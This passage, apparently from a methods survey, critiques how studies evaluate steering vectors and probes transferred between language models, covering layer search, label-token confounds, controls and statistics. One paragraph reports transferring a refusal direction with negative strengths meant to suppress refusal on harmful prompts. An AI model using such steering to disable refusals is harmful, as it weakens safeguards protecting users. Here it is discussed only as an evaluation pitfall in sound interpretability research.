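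A researcher who searched every depth in the Ventriloquist set-up for the highest score would have reported the last layer and its 70%. That result would be real, but success at the last layer is the weakest evidence of how the models represent a concept internally. The scores are also imprecise because they come from only 100 questions. In the paper's main experiment, also on 100 MMLU questions, the hybrid of Llama's layers and Qwen's output head scored 48% instead of 58%.

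Depth matters a lot even without transfer. Sadeghi and Becker steered each of their three models with its own mean difference at ten depths. The table shows six of those depths. As in the transfer test, they measured truthfulness by answer margin and sentiment by the log-odds of positive words.

| Depth | LLaMA, truth | Qwen, truth | Gemma, truth | LLaMA, sentiment | Qwen, sentiment | Gemma, sentiment |
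|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | −0.016 | 0.063 | 0.014 | 0.071 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| 0.3125 | 0.455 | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.300 | 0.364 | 0.253 |
| 0.4375 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.849 | 0.589 | 0.732 |
| 0.5 | 0.194 | 0.562 | 0.381 | 1.109 | 0.668 | 0.967 |
| 0.625 | 0.065 | 0.121 | 0.047 | 1.097 | 1.041 | 0.772 |
| 0.875 | 0.011 | 0.136 | 0.033 | 1.135 | 1.359 | 0.564 |

In LLaMA, the truthfulness effect falls from 0.455 at layer 10 to 0.011 at layer 28, while the sentiment effect is largest at layer 28. No single layer is best for both concepts. Sadeghi and Becker set the side-effect budget separately for each layer, and the budget was larger at layer 28, so weaker steering doesn't explain the drop in the truthfulness effect.

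Probe accuracy would not have revealed that steering LLaMA at layer 28 did almost nothing. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random true answer above a random false one. The best truthfulness probe had an AUC of 0.960 at layer 14 and still 0.937 at layer 28.

Dividing by effects this small gives strange ratios. At each layer, Sadeghi and Becker used half of their held-out data to choose the best of six steering directions, and the other half to compare it with the mean difference. For truthfulness in Qwen, the chosen direction had 2.41 times the effect of the mean difference at layer 20, where the mean difference moved the margin by only 0.125 nats. In Gemma, the ratios were −0.80 at layer 36 and −0.94 at layer 42, because the directions that looked best on one half of the data moved the answers the wrong way on the other.

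Transfer ratios are misleading in the same way when the native effect is weak, as with the ratio of 2.6 in the previous section. Searching for the highest transfer ratio is even riskier than searching for the largest effect, because it favours layers where the native vector barely works.

Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem in their transfer ratios by fixing one layer per model in advance (layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA and Qwen, and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma). These layers aren't always the best ones. LLaMA's own truthfulness vector, for example, works about a third better at layer 10. The layer sweep steered each model only with its own vectors, so the transfer results cover only the fixed layers.

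### Rules for choosing a layer pair

The simplest rule is to pair layers at the same fraction of depth. If the source has 28 layers and the target has 32, target layer 20 corresponds to source layer 17.5, which the researcher rounds down to 17. Once she has fixed the fraction, she has no layer pairs to search through, so she can't inflate the result by picking a pair that did well by chance. But the rule assumes that layers at the same relative depth do corresponding work in both models, and they may not.

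The best defence of a layer search is that a transfer can fail at a fixed depth because one model forms the concept earlier than the other, even though both represent it in the same way. The layer maps that Sudakov and colleagues trained across 42 ordered pairs of models give this some support. Their method, MATCHA, learns layer blends that mostly follow relative depth, but each target layer draws on a band of source layers, and the band curves away from the diagonal when the models differ in depth.

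Their method also reconstructed activations better than relative depth did. For maps from shallower to deeper models, the mapped activation's nearest neighbour was the real target activation in 81% of cases, compared with 69% under relative depth.

For two 32-layer models, a band within three layers of the diagonal still leaves 212 layer pairs to search. On 100 prompts, the best of 212 independent null pairs would score about 14 points too high, only slightly less than the 16 points for all 1,024 pairs.

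Chen and colleagues instead fixed a layer in the smaller model and picked the layer in the larger one with the highest average correlation under SVCCA. SVCCA reduces each layer's activations to their main directions of variation, then finds the combinations that correlate best across the two models. Choosing layers this way paired layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, where matching by relative depth would have given layer 12.

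The correlation rule never uses steering results, so it can't choose a layer because it happened to score well. But a high correlation, like a high R² for a map, may reveal little about the concept. The rule also doesn't specify which layer to use in the first model. Chen and colleagues mostly worked with middle layers but used a pair at about three quarters of the depth for steering. If a researcher tries several starting layers and reports the best, she may still be selecting a lucky score, even if she uses the correlation rule.

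With a validation split, a researcher can choose the layers using steering results on one set of prompts and report the effect on another. This finds the layers that work for the concept being studied, but it requires more prompts and, for a probe, labelled examples.

Researchers who report results for every pair of layers don't have to choose one. But readers tend to look at the highest number in a grid, so researchers should still decide in advance which summary to report, such as the median over pairs at similar depths.

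### What re-selecting a probe changes

Sudakov and colleagues show how much choosing a layer after the mapping can affect the result. They trained probes at every layer of one model, the receiver, to detect whether an answer to a trivia question was correct. They then mapped another model's activations into the receiver's layers and scored them with a receiver probe. In their main test, they chose the layer whose probe worked best on the receiver's own activations. In an additional test, they chose the layer whose probe worked best on the mapped activations of a validation set. They report AUC on separate test data for both tests.

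Over the 42 pairs, re-selection raised the average AUC from 0.674 to 0.703 for a version of MATCHA that uses the same blend of layers for every text, from 0.664 to 0.696 for a version without its two-layer network, and from 0.641 to 0.668 for a plain neural network. These averages come from the paper's results for individual pairs. The gains are about as large as MATCHA's advantage over relative depth in the main test, which ranged from 0.004 to 0.037 depending on the models' relative depths.

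Re-selection also changed which method won. The table shows how many of the 42 pairs each of six methods won. Five other methods won the remaining pairs.

| Method | Wins with the receiver's usual probe | Wins with the re-selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 9 | 10 |
| MATCHA, same layer blend for every text | 6 | 1 |
| MATCHA without its two-layer network | 11 | 9 |
| Plain neural network | 4 | 2 |
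| Relative depth | 3 | 7 |
| Optimal transport | 6 | 9 |

For some pairs, re-selection turns failure into modest success. When Llama-3.2-3B's activations were mapped into Qwen2.5-1.5B using relative depth, the receiver's usual probe had an AUC of 0.521, barely above chance, while the re-selected probe reached 0.632.

These gains appear on separate test data, so luck in the validation set can't explain them. They may arise because the map reconstructs some layers better than others, so the best layer for the receiver's own activations isn't the best for mapped ones. But re-selecting the layer requires labelled examples from the model whose activations the probe reads. A researcher who uses such labels can't claim that the transfer worked without them, and could have trained a probe on that model directly. Making the same choice among the receiver's 16 to 36 layers with a shuffled map would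 show how much of the gain depends on a real match between the models.

Sudakov and colleagues also searched over steering strength when they transferred a refusal direction. For each model pair and method, they chose the strength based on how often the steered model complied with harmful validation prompts. Strengths could be positive or negative, and negative values were meant to suppress refusal. For six of the 42 pairs, all involving Qwen2.5-1.5B or Qwen2.5-3B, the best strength for MATCHA was positive, which should have made the model refuse more. The map may have reversed the direction, strong steering with either sign may have disrupted refusal, or no strength may have worked well, so that noise determined the choice. None of these would support the claim that the refusal direction transferred as intended. A researcher should therefore fix the sign in advance or search both signs for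 the controls too.

### How to search and still have a fair test

The researcher should write down the grid of layers, strengths and token positions before she steers anything. She divides the prompts into two sets by question or topic, so that near-copies of a prompt don't end up in both. She runs the whole grid on the first set, picks the best combination, and measures it on the second. If the vector only changes answers at random, a combination that scored 66% on the first set should score about 50% on the second. Each set has to be large enough by itself, because splitting 100 prompts into two sets of 50 would raise the standard deviation of the score from 5 points to about 7.

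Every control should go through the same search as the transferred vector. For a random-direction control, the researcher picks the best combination on the first set of prompts and measures it on the second. A random vector has no source layer, so she needs to draw a new vector for each pair of source and target layers. If she draws only one per target layer, the control gets 32 tries while the transferred vector gets 1,024.

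The native vector doesn't depend on a source layer either. She should measure its effect at the target layer chosen for the transferred vector and at its own best layer, chosen on the first set of prompts. If the transferred vector has 90% of the native effect at a layer where the native vector hardly works, comparing it with the native vector at its best layer will show how weak that effect is.

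If she can't get a second set of prompts, she can compare the best transferred result with the best result from each of the random searches on the same prompts. As with single random vectors, 19 random searches are enough for a one-in-20 test. She doesn't need to know how strongly neighbouring layers are correlated, because the correlation limits the random searches in a similar way. But 19 searches over 6,144 combinations with 100 prompts each require about 11.7 million answers. Testing only eight depths per model and three strengths would reduce this to about 365,000, and should miss little because neighbouring layers are similar.

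Finally, she should publish the full grid of results for each strength and each pair of models, with source layers on one axis and target layers on the other. She should include a random control on the same colour scale for comparison. If the two models match over a range of depths, the transferred vector should beat the control across a band of neighbouring layer pairs, roughly along the diagonal. A single strong layer pair surrounded by weak ones is more likely to be luck.

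## Narrow prompt sets and effects on the answer label alone

A transfer can pass all the earlier checks even if the transferred vector doesn't represent the concept. A researcher might fit the map on neutral text, choose the layers in advance, and find that the vector outperforms both random directions and shuffled maps. But if her prompts offer two answers and she counts how often the target model picks one of them, a vector that only makes the model more likely to write that answer's label will look like a success. Such a vector should also transfer easily, because any model that can write the label must have some way of producing it.

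### How a label gets into a steering vector

The score a language model gives to a possible next word w, called its logit, is u_w·h, where h is the final activation and u_w is the word's output vector. If we ignore the final normalisation, adding αv to h changes the gap between the scores of "contradiction" and "entailment" by

α(u_contradiction − u_entailment)·v.

Steering in the last layer adds a constant to each word's score, regardless of the prompt. Steering a few layers earlier can have nearly the same effect.

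A steering vector gains a component along this direction if the positive texts tend to end in one label and the negative texts in another. With multiple-choice questions, researchers can shuffle the answer letters so that neither letter always goes with the behaviour. Even so, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering was unreliable from one question to the next, often because the vectors were biased towards a particular answer token or position. Shuffling also can't help when all the answers a model gets right have the same label.

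### A repair that broke correct answers

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked models whether a premise entails or contradicts a hypothesis. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was right on over 99% of the 11,427 entailments and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

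The steering vector was built from the difference in activations between 100 contradictions that the model got right when shown examples first and 100 that it got wrong. The two groups differ little in meaning because both consist of contradictions, but the first group's activations end on the word "contradiction" and the second group's on "entailment". The difference was scaled to length 1 and added with a strength of 1.5 at layer 13 of 16.

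When only the contradictions were steered, the model got all of them right. It kept its accuracy on the entailments only because those were not steered. Steering 500 entailments from rules the model already handled lowered its accuracy on them from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 errors were false answers of "contradiction". A vector built from the first principal component had a similar effect, lowering accuracy to 44.2%. On MNLI, a collection of more natural sentence pairs, vectors built from the model's failures lowered accuracy to 35.4% on relations it had handled well.

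A standard side-effect check would have missed this. The answer to a trivia question, for example, is never "contradiction", so a push towards that word hardly affects the model's answers. The rules the model already handles are a better test because they use the same two labels. Testing on those rules suits claims that a vector improves an ability. For a vector meant to change a preference, such as how favourably the model writes, some loss of accuracy on opposite cases may be the intended effect.

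The vector would also have passed a random-direction control, since random vectors of the same length left the answers unchanged. But a vector computed after shuffling the "right" and "wrong" groups also turned every answer into "contradiction". Yuan and Vlachos explain that activations this late in the model differ mainly along the label direction, so even a shuffled difference lies along it. They report only one shuffle, though, and the sign of a shuffled vector should be arbitrary, so other shuffles might well have pushed answers towards "entailment".

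### Comparing the vector with a constant

To test the label explanation directly, Yuan and Vlachos added a constant to the labels' output scores instead of steering the model. The constant had a size of 3, to match the shift that steering produced. They compared the two methods on 100 questions from each of three other reasoning tests, about family relations, spatial positions and chains of category rules.

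| Test | Llama, unsteered | Llama, steering | Llama, constant | Qwen, unsteered | Qwen, steering | Qwen, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR (family) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 44% | 56% | 56% |
| SpartQA (space) | 71% | 29% | 29% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| ProntoQA (categories) | 54% | 46% | 46% | 78% | 22% | 22% |

The two methods match in every row, but for Llama this is weaker evidence than it seems. Llama's scores before and after steering add up to 100% because it went from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction". Any intervention strong enough to force that label would give the same scores. Comparing individual outputs is more informative. When the models sampled their answers at random, outputs from the two methods still agreed, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.94.

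The most direct evidence comes from a small test in which the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning followed by a label. Steering only the label token recovered all the contradictions, while steering only the reasoning recovered none. If the vector had repaired the reasoning, steering the reasoning alone should have improved the labels. However, a vector added at layer 13 of 16 has few layers left in which to affect the reasoning, so the result doesn't rule out a useful vector at an earlier layer. At layer 2, the paper's vector raised accuracy from 63.4% to 78.9% but turned 3,465 correct answers into wrong ones.

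Yuan and Vlachos did not measure the cosine between their vector and u_contradiction − u_entailment. This check requires only the model's weights and would have shown how much of their vector lies along the label direction.

### A conflict over which strengths work

The 40.4% result comes from a steering strength of 1.5. The preprint is inconsistent about weaker steering. In the main text, Yuan and Vlachos write that strengths up to 0.5 are too weak to recover the contradictions, that strengths from 1.0 override the answers everywhere, and that no strength in between works. Their table of strengths, for steering applied to all items, shows the opposite.

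| Strength | Accuracy on the original data | Accuracy on CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | 68.3% | 50.0% |

If these figures cover both kinds of item, weak steering fixed every contradiction without breaking any entailment, and accuracy collapsed at 1.5 because the steering was too strong. According to an appendix, the perfect scores cover contradictions only. But the unsteered model got no contradictions right, so the 69.6% in the first row must include entailments. The preprint doesn't resolve this conflict, so the drop to 40.4% is firm evidence only about steering at 1.5.

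Perfect accuracy at a lower strength still wouldn't prove that the vector repaired the reasoning. Suppose the model's score for "contradiction" minus its score for "entailment" is −1 on every contradiction and −5 on every entailment, so it always answers "entailment". A vector that adds 3 to this difference changes the values to 2 and −2, which makes every answer right. At a higher strength that adds 6, the values become 5 and 1, and the model always answers "contradiction". The lower strength works because the model's scores already separated the two cases perfectly and only the threshold had to change.

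The researcher should therefore plot accuracy on both kinds of item at every strength, for the vector and for a range of constants. If the vector beats the best constant, it must affect some prompts differently from others. Otherwise, a threshold change explains the result.

### From Llama to Qwen

Yuan and Vlachos also transferred Llama's vector to Qwen-3.5-9B. They fitted a ridge map on 1,000 pairs of activations from the last prompt token, taken at layer 13 in Llama and layer 32 in Qwen. The transferred vector raised Qwen's accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%.

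The fitting prompts came from the same data as the vector, and there were fewer of them than Llama's width of 2,048, so the label contrast could have leaked into the map. But a second map, fitted on unrelated Wikipedia text, gave 95.2% accuracy. With a random orthogonal map, accuracy stayed at 6.2%. These results are hard to explain by leakage or by steering in an arbitrary direction. Taken alone, they might suggest that the two models share a representation of contradiction.

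A shared label direction is the simpler explanation. In a model's late layers, the activation at the last token must largely determine which word comes next. A map fitted on ordinary text therefore learns to match Llama's state just before it writes a given word with Qwen's state just before it writes the same word. The map then turns a vector that makes Llama more likely to write "contradiction" into one that does the same in Qwen, whether or not either model can recognise a contradiction. Gorbett and Jana's hybrids answered questions only when the map joined the models' final layers, which also supports this explanation.

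The high score also depends on the test items, which Yuan and Vlachos don't describe. Qwen's starting accuracy of 6.2% is close to the 5.7% of contradictions it detected elsewhere in their study, so the test probably consisted mostly of contradictions. A model that always answered "contradiction" would score very well on such a test. They don't report accuracy on entailments separately for this transfer, although a push toward the "contradiction" label would lower it.

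Qwen's own vector is further evidence against shared reasoning. On 500 entailments, it reduced wrong "contradiction" answers from 270 to 129, so it pushed towards "entailment". Vectors made by the same method in the two models therefore push towards opposite labels, which is hard to explain if both represent the same repair. The Qwen figures call for some caution, because another table reports 100% accuracy on contradictions for the same kind of steering.

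The transfer supports a narrow version of the claim about matched directions, because a map fitted on unrelated text seems to match the directions for writing a label. It provides no evidence that the models detect contradictions in the same way.

### Changing the labels and the question

Changing the answer labels can show whether a transferred vector affects the concept or only the label. The researcher keeps the vector and changes only the allowed answers, for example from "entailment" and "contradiction" to "A" and "B", then swaps the letters' meanings. A vector that improves contradiction detection should help under either assignment, but one that only promotes the word "contradiction" probably would not. Yuan and Vlachos also tried other labels, but they did so to confirm that the model's failure and the label-aligned vectors persisted, not to make this distinction.

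To test a sentiment vector, a researcher can ask the model both "Is this review positive?" and "Is this review negative?" about the same texts. A vector that makes the model interpret reviews as more favourable should raise the probability of "yes" for the first question and lower it for the second, whereas a vector that only promotes the answer "yes" raises it for both.

Experimenters should also count answers that don't fit the required format. Steering raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B from 0% to 100% on CLUTRR and SpartQA because the unsteered replies contained no answer that Yuan and Vlachos's program could read, while the steered replies gave labels in the expected form. Yuan and Vlachos attribute the gain to an imposed label that happened to be right, but a single label couldn't score 100% on a set with both answers, and the steered CLUTRR labels were mixed. Even when they searched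 the unsteered CLUTRR replies for either label, accuracy reached only 12%. The unsteered model may have failed because it couldn't finish an answer rather than because it couldn't reason, and the gain alone doesn't show which.

Vectors can also pick up formatting in less obvious ways. *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT with features that a separate tool had found in the same model. A vector's closest matches almost never included features for its intended concept. Some vectors seemed to resemble features, but mostly those for formatting and syntax. The vectors that affected behaviour most were trained by gradient descent, and they were nearly orthogonal to the concept features.

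### A map built only from output words

A transferred vector may work by promoting certain words, and label directions are one case of this. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee and colleagues transferred steering vectors from the middle and late layers of one model to another in the same family, using a map fitted only on the output vectors of 100,000 tokens.

The Llama 3 experiments used seven behaviours from multiple-choice tests, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. As steering strength changed, the effects of the transferred vectors mostly followed the same trend as those of the native ones. The GPT-2 experiments subtracted a toxicity vector while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to produce toxic text. Transferred and native vectors mostly reduced toxicity by similar amounts. Neither set of experiments included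 steering with random vectors for comparison.

The map could carry these effects because it sends each word's output vector in the source model close to that word's output vector in the target model. If a steering vector is roughly a sum of output vectors for "wait", "delay" and "future", the transferred vector will promote the same words. Lee and colleagues found that their reversed vector for immediate rewards, taken from a late layer, lay closest to words such as "wait" and "delay", and that their toxicity vectors lay close to swear words.

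For toxicity, this suggests that subtracting the transferred vector lowers the toxicity score simply by making swear words less likely. Lowering the probability of a fixed list of words might have worked as well, even if the models' internal representations of toxicity did not match.

A constant push towards one answer label would not explain the multiple-choice results, because Lee and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers. A push towards "(a)" would help on about half of the questions and hurt on the rest. The vector's effect had to depend on the content of the options, but it could still do so crudely, for example by favouring whichever option contains words about waiting.

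Lee and colleagues conclude that the alignment between output vectors persists through the hidden layers. They argue that because layers only add to the activation, a vector added early can survive to the end and raise the scores of the words it resembles. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) provides some support from one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which trained steering vectors added at most of the layers produced a similar average shift in the final activation. But Murphy and Brostow's vocabulary-only map lost much of its accuracy in early layers, so output words don't account for everything an activation map carries.

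The logit-bias baseline also applies here. The researcher measures how much the transferred vector changes each word's score, averaged over neutral prompts. She then removes the vector, adds those fixed changes to the target model's scores, and repeats the test. If the fixed changes work as well as steering, the vector's effect comes from a general preference for certain words. If steering works better, some of its effect depends on how the target model processes the particular prompt.

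### What an average over concepts hides

Chen and colleagues measured their language transfer on open-ended replies, which avoids answer labels. They used 163 prompts, none of which asked for a particular language, and classified the replies with a language detector. Averaged across 20 languages, Gemma-2-9B's own vectors produced the intended language in 32% of replies, and vectors from Gemma-2-2B did so in 22%. Few individual languages showed the moderately good transfer suggested by the ratio of these averages, about 0.7.

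| Intended language | Native vector, 9B | Vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 9% | 62% |
| Average of all 20 | 32% | 22% |

Six languages reached at least 53% with the transferred vector, and twelve stayed at 4% or below. With 163 prompts, this difference is not due to chance. The 95% interval is 77 to 89% for German and 2 to 9% for Greek.

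Weak native vectors also inflate the average ratio. In French, Portuguese, Italian and Dutch, the larger model's own vector worked in less than 10% of replies, while the transferred one worked in 53 to 69%. Chen and colleagues cap each language's ratio at 1 in their plot, so these four appear as perfect transfers even though the native vector failed. Among the eleven languages where the native vector worked in at least 10% of replies, the ratio of the averages is only 0.34.

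Transfer worked better for languages that are common in OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used to fit the map. The map may have failed on Czech because that text contained little Czech. But in the opposite direction, from the larger model to the smaller, Greek reached 48%, compared with 85% for the native vector. The two maps were trained together on the same text, so the amount of Greek in that text can't be the whole explanation.

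Results were weaker for instructions about format, such as writing in capital letters, which Chen and colleagues tested on the instruction-tuned versions of the two models. No transferred vector beat the native one, and transfers to the larger model generally did poorly. The researchers suspect the map was the problem, because they computed these vectors at the end of chat-formatted prompts, and the text used to fit the map didn't contain the markers that chat formatting adds. Some vectors were also noisy because they came from only about ten pairs of prompts.

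Such variation also occurs without transfer. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, steered two models, each with its own vectors for writing preferences, and found large differences between traits. Some effects were also weaker on tasks such as writing emails than on the style examples. A transfer study should therefore report every concept separately, with the native effect beside the transferred one. A claim about concepts in general needs evidence from more than the two or three that worked.

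### Open-ended answers beside multiple choice

Multiple choice is convenient because scoring requires only one token, but a steering effect may not carry over to longer answers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) took steering settings from multiple-choice tests and applied them to open-ended answers, which judges scored for the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
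|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced it, and steering in either direction increased hallucination. If only the positive direction had been tested, the hallucination result would have looked like a success.

Multiple-choice and open-ended tests sometimes agree on which steering method works best. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) made multiple-choice questions open-ended by removing the answer options, and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 10. The mean difference was the best method on most data sets in both formats. The conversion is easy, so a transfer study can usually run both versions on the same questions.

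Scoring open-ended answers has its own risks. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge may score as hallucination even though the steering has failed. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), steering controlled properties of free-form summaries, but strong steering made the model invent content that fitted the intended property and wasn't in the source. The researcher should have the judge rate coherence separately, and accuracy too if the task has a source text, and should read a sample of the answers herself.

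Some scores improve under almost any disturbance. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, found that vectors for one family of biases also lowered the scores for the others, and that any sufficiently large push reduced measured bias. Social bias tests have a similar weakness. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated ones, and the difference was not visible in the overall score. Reporting how often the model gives each kind of answer would reveal it.

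### How many prompts, and how different

Huang and colleagues tested each concept on 50 questions. Suppose the target gives the intended answer to 25 of 50 questions without steering and to 35 with the transferred vector. The Wilson interval, which works better than the usual approximation for small samples, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.7, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval for the steered rate runs from 56 to 81%.

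For the effect of steering, the researcher should use the fact that both runs answered the same questions. Say steering changed 12 answers to the intended one and 2 away from it. The gain is (12 − 2)/50, or 20 points, and its standard error is

√(12 + 2 − (12 − 2)²/50) / 50 = 0.069,

or about 7 points. The 95% interval for the gain is therefore about 6 to 34 points. If the native vector gained 30 points, the transfer ratio is 0.67. Even if we treat the native gain as exact, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1, which covers both a poor transfer and a complete one. Narrowing the gain to within 5 points either way would take about 370 questions, assuming steering changes the same share of answers. A perfect score is also less certain than it looks, since 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of 93%.

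These calculations treat the questions as independent, but a large set made from a few templates can still be narrow. Yuan and Vlachos tested the unsteered Llama on 16,384 items from only four families of rules. They split the items into six groups, some with new names or longer chains of reasoning. Accuracy was 99% in two groups and 50% in two others, which they interpret as sensitivity to unfamiliar names and pairings. But the model got every contradiction wrong and all but about 30 of the entailments right, so its accuracy in each group is almost exactly the share of entailments in that group. The differences between groups therefore reflect their mix of labels, and adding more items of the same kind would only have measured that mix more precisely.

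The researcher should therefore balance the labels within each group, report accuracy separately for each label, and compute intervals by resampling whole templates or topics instead of single prompts. If the intervals become very wide, she needs more kinds of prompts.

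## Judging a transferred probe

A transferred probe is easier to test than a transferred steering vector, because the researcher doesn't have to intervene in the target model. She runs the target on labelled texts, computes the probe's score for each and checks whether positive texts score higher than negative ones. The usual measure is AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections), which is 0.5 for a probe that does no better than chance. A high AUROC can show different things about the two models, depending on what the labels describe.

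### Labels about the text and labels about the model

Sentiment is a property of the text. A review that calls a meal delicious is positive regardless of which model processes it, and any competent model encodes that. If a sentiment probe transfers, both models encode the review's sentiment in ways that the map can match, but this doesn't show that they share an opinion or any other internal state. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness labels also don't depend on what either model would answer, because they come from TruthfulQA's answer key. Their probe might detect what a model represents as true, or it might detect wording typical of popular myths.

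Labels that depend on a model's own behaviour are a harder test for a transferred probe, because they can differ between source and target. For their "unknown" concept, Sadeghi and Becker had each model answer 4,000 short factual questions six times and labelled a question positive for that model if none of its answers was correct. The models' labels agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.56 to 0.65. Even so, the transferred probes predicted the target's own labels with AUROCs of 0.870 to 0.928, compared with 0.915 to 0.945 for the target's own probes.

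This still doesn't show that the probe detects the target's state. A question about an obscure film producer is hard for every model, so a probe that only detects obscurity would predict failures in both models. The target also declined to answer most of the positive questions (68 to 92%, depending on the model), so the probe may mainly detect that the model is about to write "I don't know".

The questions on which the two models' labels differ would be more informative. With kappas around 0.6, there should be several hundred per pair. On these, a LLaMA probe that detects Qwen's state should give higher scores when Qwen fails and LLaMA succeeds than when the reverse is true. A probe that only detects obscurity should separate the two groups at about chance (0.5), and one that detects how likely LLaMA is to fail should fall below 0.5.

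### Frozen and retrained probes

Chen and colleagues transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, two small models trained on the same data, and tested them on eight classification data sets. Most probes used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. For each data set, they trained a probe on the 1 to 50 features whose average activity in the smaller model differed most between positive and negative texts. They then mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space and computed the same features from the result.

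Chen and colleagues either kept the probe frozen or retrained it on the larger model's labelled examples. For comparison, they used features from an autoencoder trained on the larger model, and randomly chosen features. Averaged over the data sets, the retrained probes almost matched probes on the larger model's own autoencoder features at every number of features. The frozen probes beat random features on most data sets. They also trained a probe on the smaller model's whole activation and applied it unchanged to the mapped activations. This probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model, which is the best evidence of transfer in this experiment because they refitted nothing.

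A retrained probe measures whether the mapped activations still contain the concept, and the original probe plays no part in the result. By the probe rule, a linear probe w′ retrained on the whole mapped activation is equivalent to the probe Nᵀw′ on the target's own activation, where N is the target-to-source matrix. The only restriction is that Nᵀw′ must lie among the directions that Nᵀ can produce. For the two Gemma models, N keeps 2,304 of 3,584 dimensions, but a random matrix of the same shape would keep just as many, so a retrained probe could do well even with a random map. Chen and colleagues' retrained probes are more informative, because they could use only the few features chosen in the smaller model. The probes' success shows that those features remain useful in the larger one.

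A frozen probe can also fail merely because its threshold is wrong for the transferred scores. Chen and colleagues report accuracy, which can fall when a map error shifts all scores equally and pushes many texts across the threshold. If the probe uses a single feature, retraining can only change the threshold or the sign, so an improvement doesn't mean that the probe has found a better direction. Reporting AUROC beside accuracy would show how much of the loss comes from the threshold.

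### When AUROC is close to its ceiling

In all twelve of Sadeghi and Becker's combinations for truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. These percentages can make the transfer look more complete than it was, because the target's own probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Near this ceiling, a large loss of separation between the two classes lowers the AUROC only a little.

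The separation scale d′ corrects for this. It is the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations, assuming that both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread. Under that assumption,

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), so d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For truthfulness, Qwen's own probe has an AUROC of 0.961, which is 0.461 above chance. The probe transferred from LLaMA keeps 81% of that margin, so its AUROC is 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.461 = 0.873. Using d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), d′ is 2.49 for Qwen's own probe and 1.61 for the transferred probe, which keeps only 65% of the separation. Across the twelve combinations, Sadeghi and Becker report 65 to 79%.

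This difference matters when the probe is used as a detector. At a threshold that flags 10% of false answers as true, the same normal model predicts that Qwen's own probe correctly flags about 89% of true answers and the transferred probe about 63%.

d′ is unstable when AUROC is close to 1. An increase in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 raises d′ from 2.90 to 3.29, so a few test texts can change d′ noticeably. The researcher should report both AUROC and d′, along with the share of positives caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, which doesn't depend on assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

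### What the wrong transfer rule does to a probe

Transferring a probe requires the target-to-source map, while transferring a steering vector requires the source-to-target map. Sadeghi and Becker also transferred each probe by the steering rule, and by a rotation, for which the two rules are the same. The table gives the transfer ratios, measured from chance.

| Source → target | Truth, probe rule | Truth, steering rule | Truth, rotation | Sentiment, probe rule | Sentiment, steering rule | Sentiment, rotation |
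|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.57 |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Gemma → LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Truthfulness probes transferred into Gemma keep only 10% of their above-chance AUROC under the steering rule, compared with 88 or 89% under the probe rule. This is probably because the steering rule gives large weights to directions along which Gemma's activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truthfulness. A researcher who mistakenly used the steering rule would have concluded that Gemma represents truthfulness differently.

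For the other targets, the wrong rule does far better, and from Gemma to Qwen it is almost as good as the right one. A high AUROC therefore doesn't prove that a study used the right rule. The wrong rule is also a poor substitute for a random control, since its output can still detect the concept.

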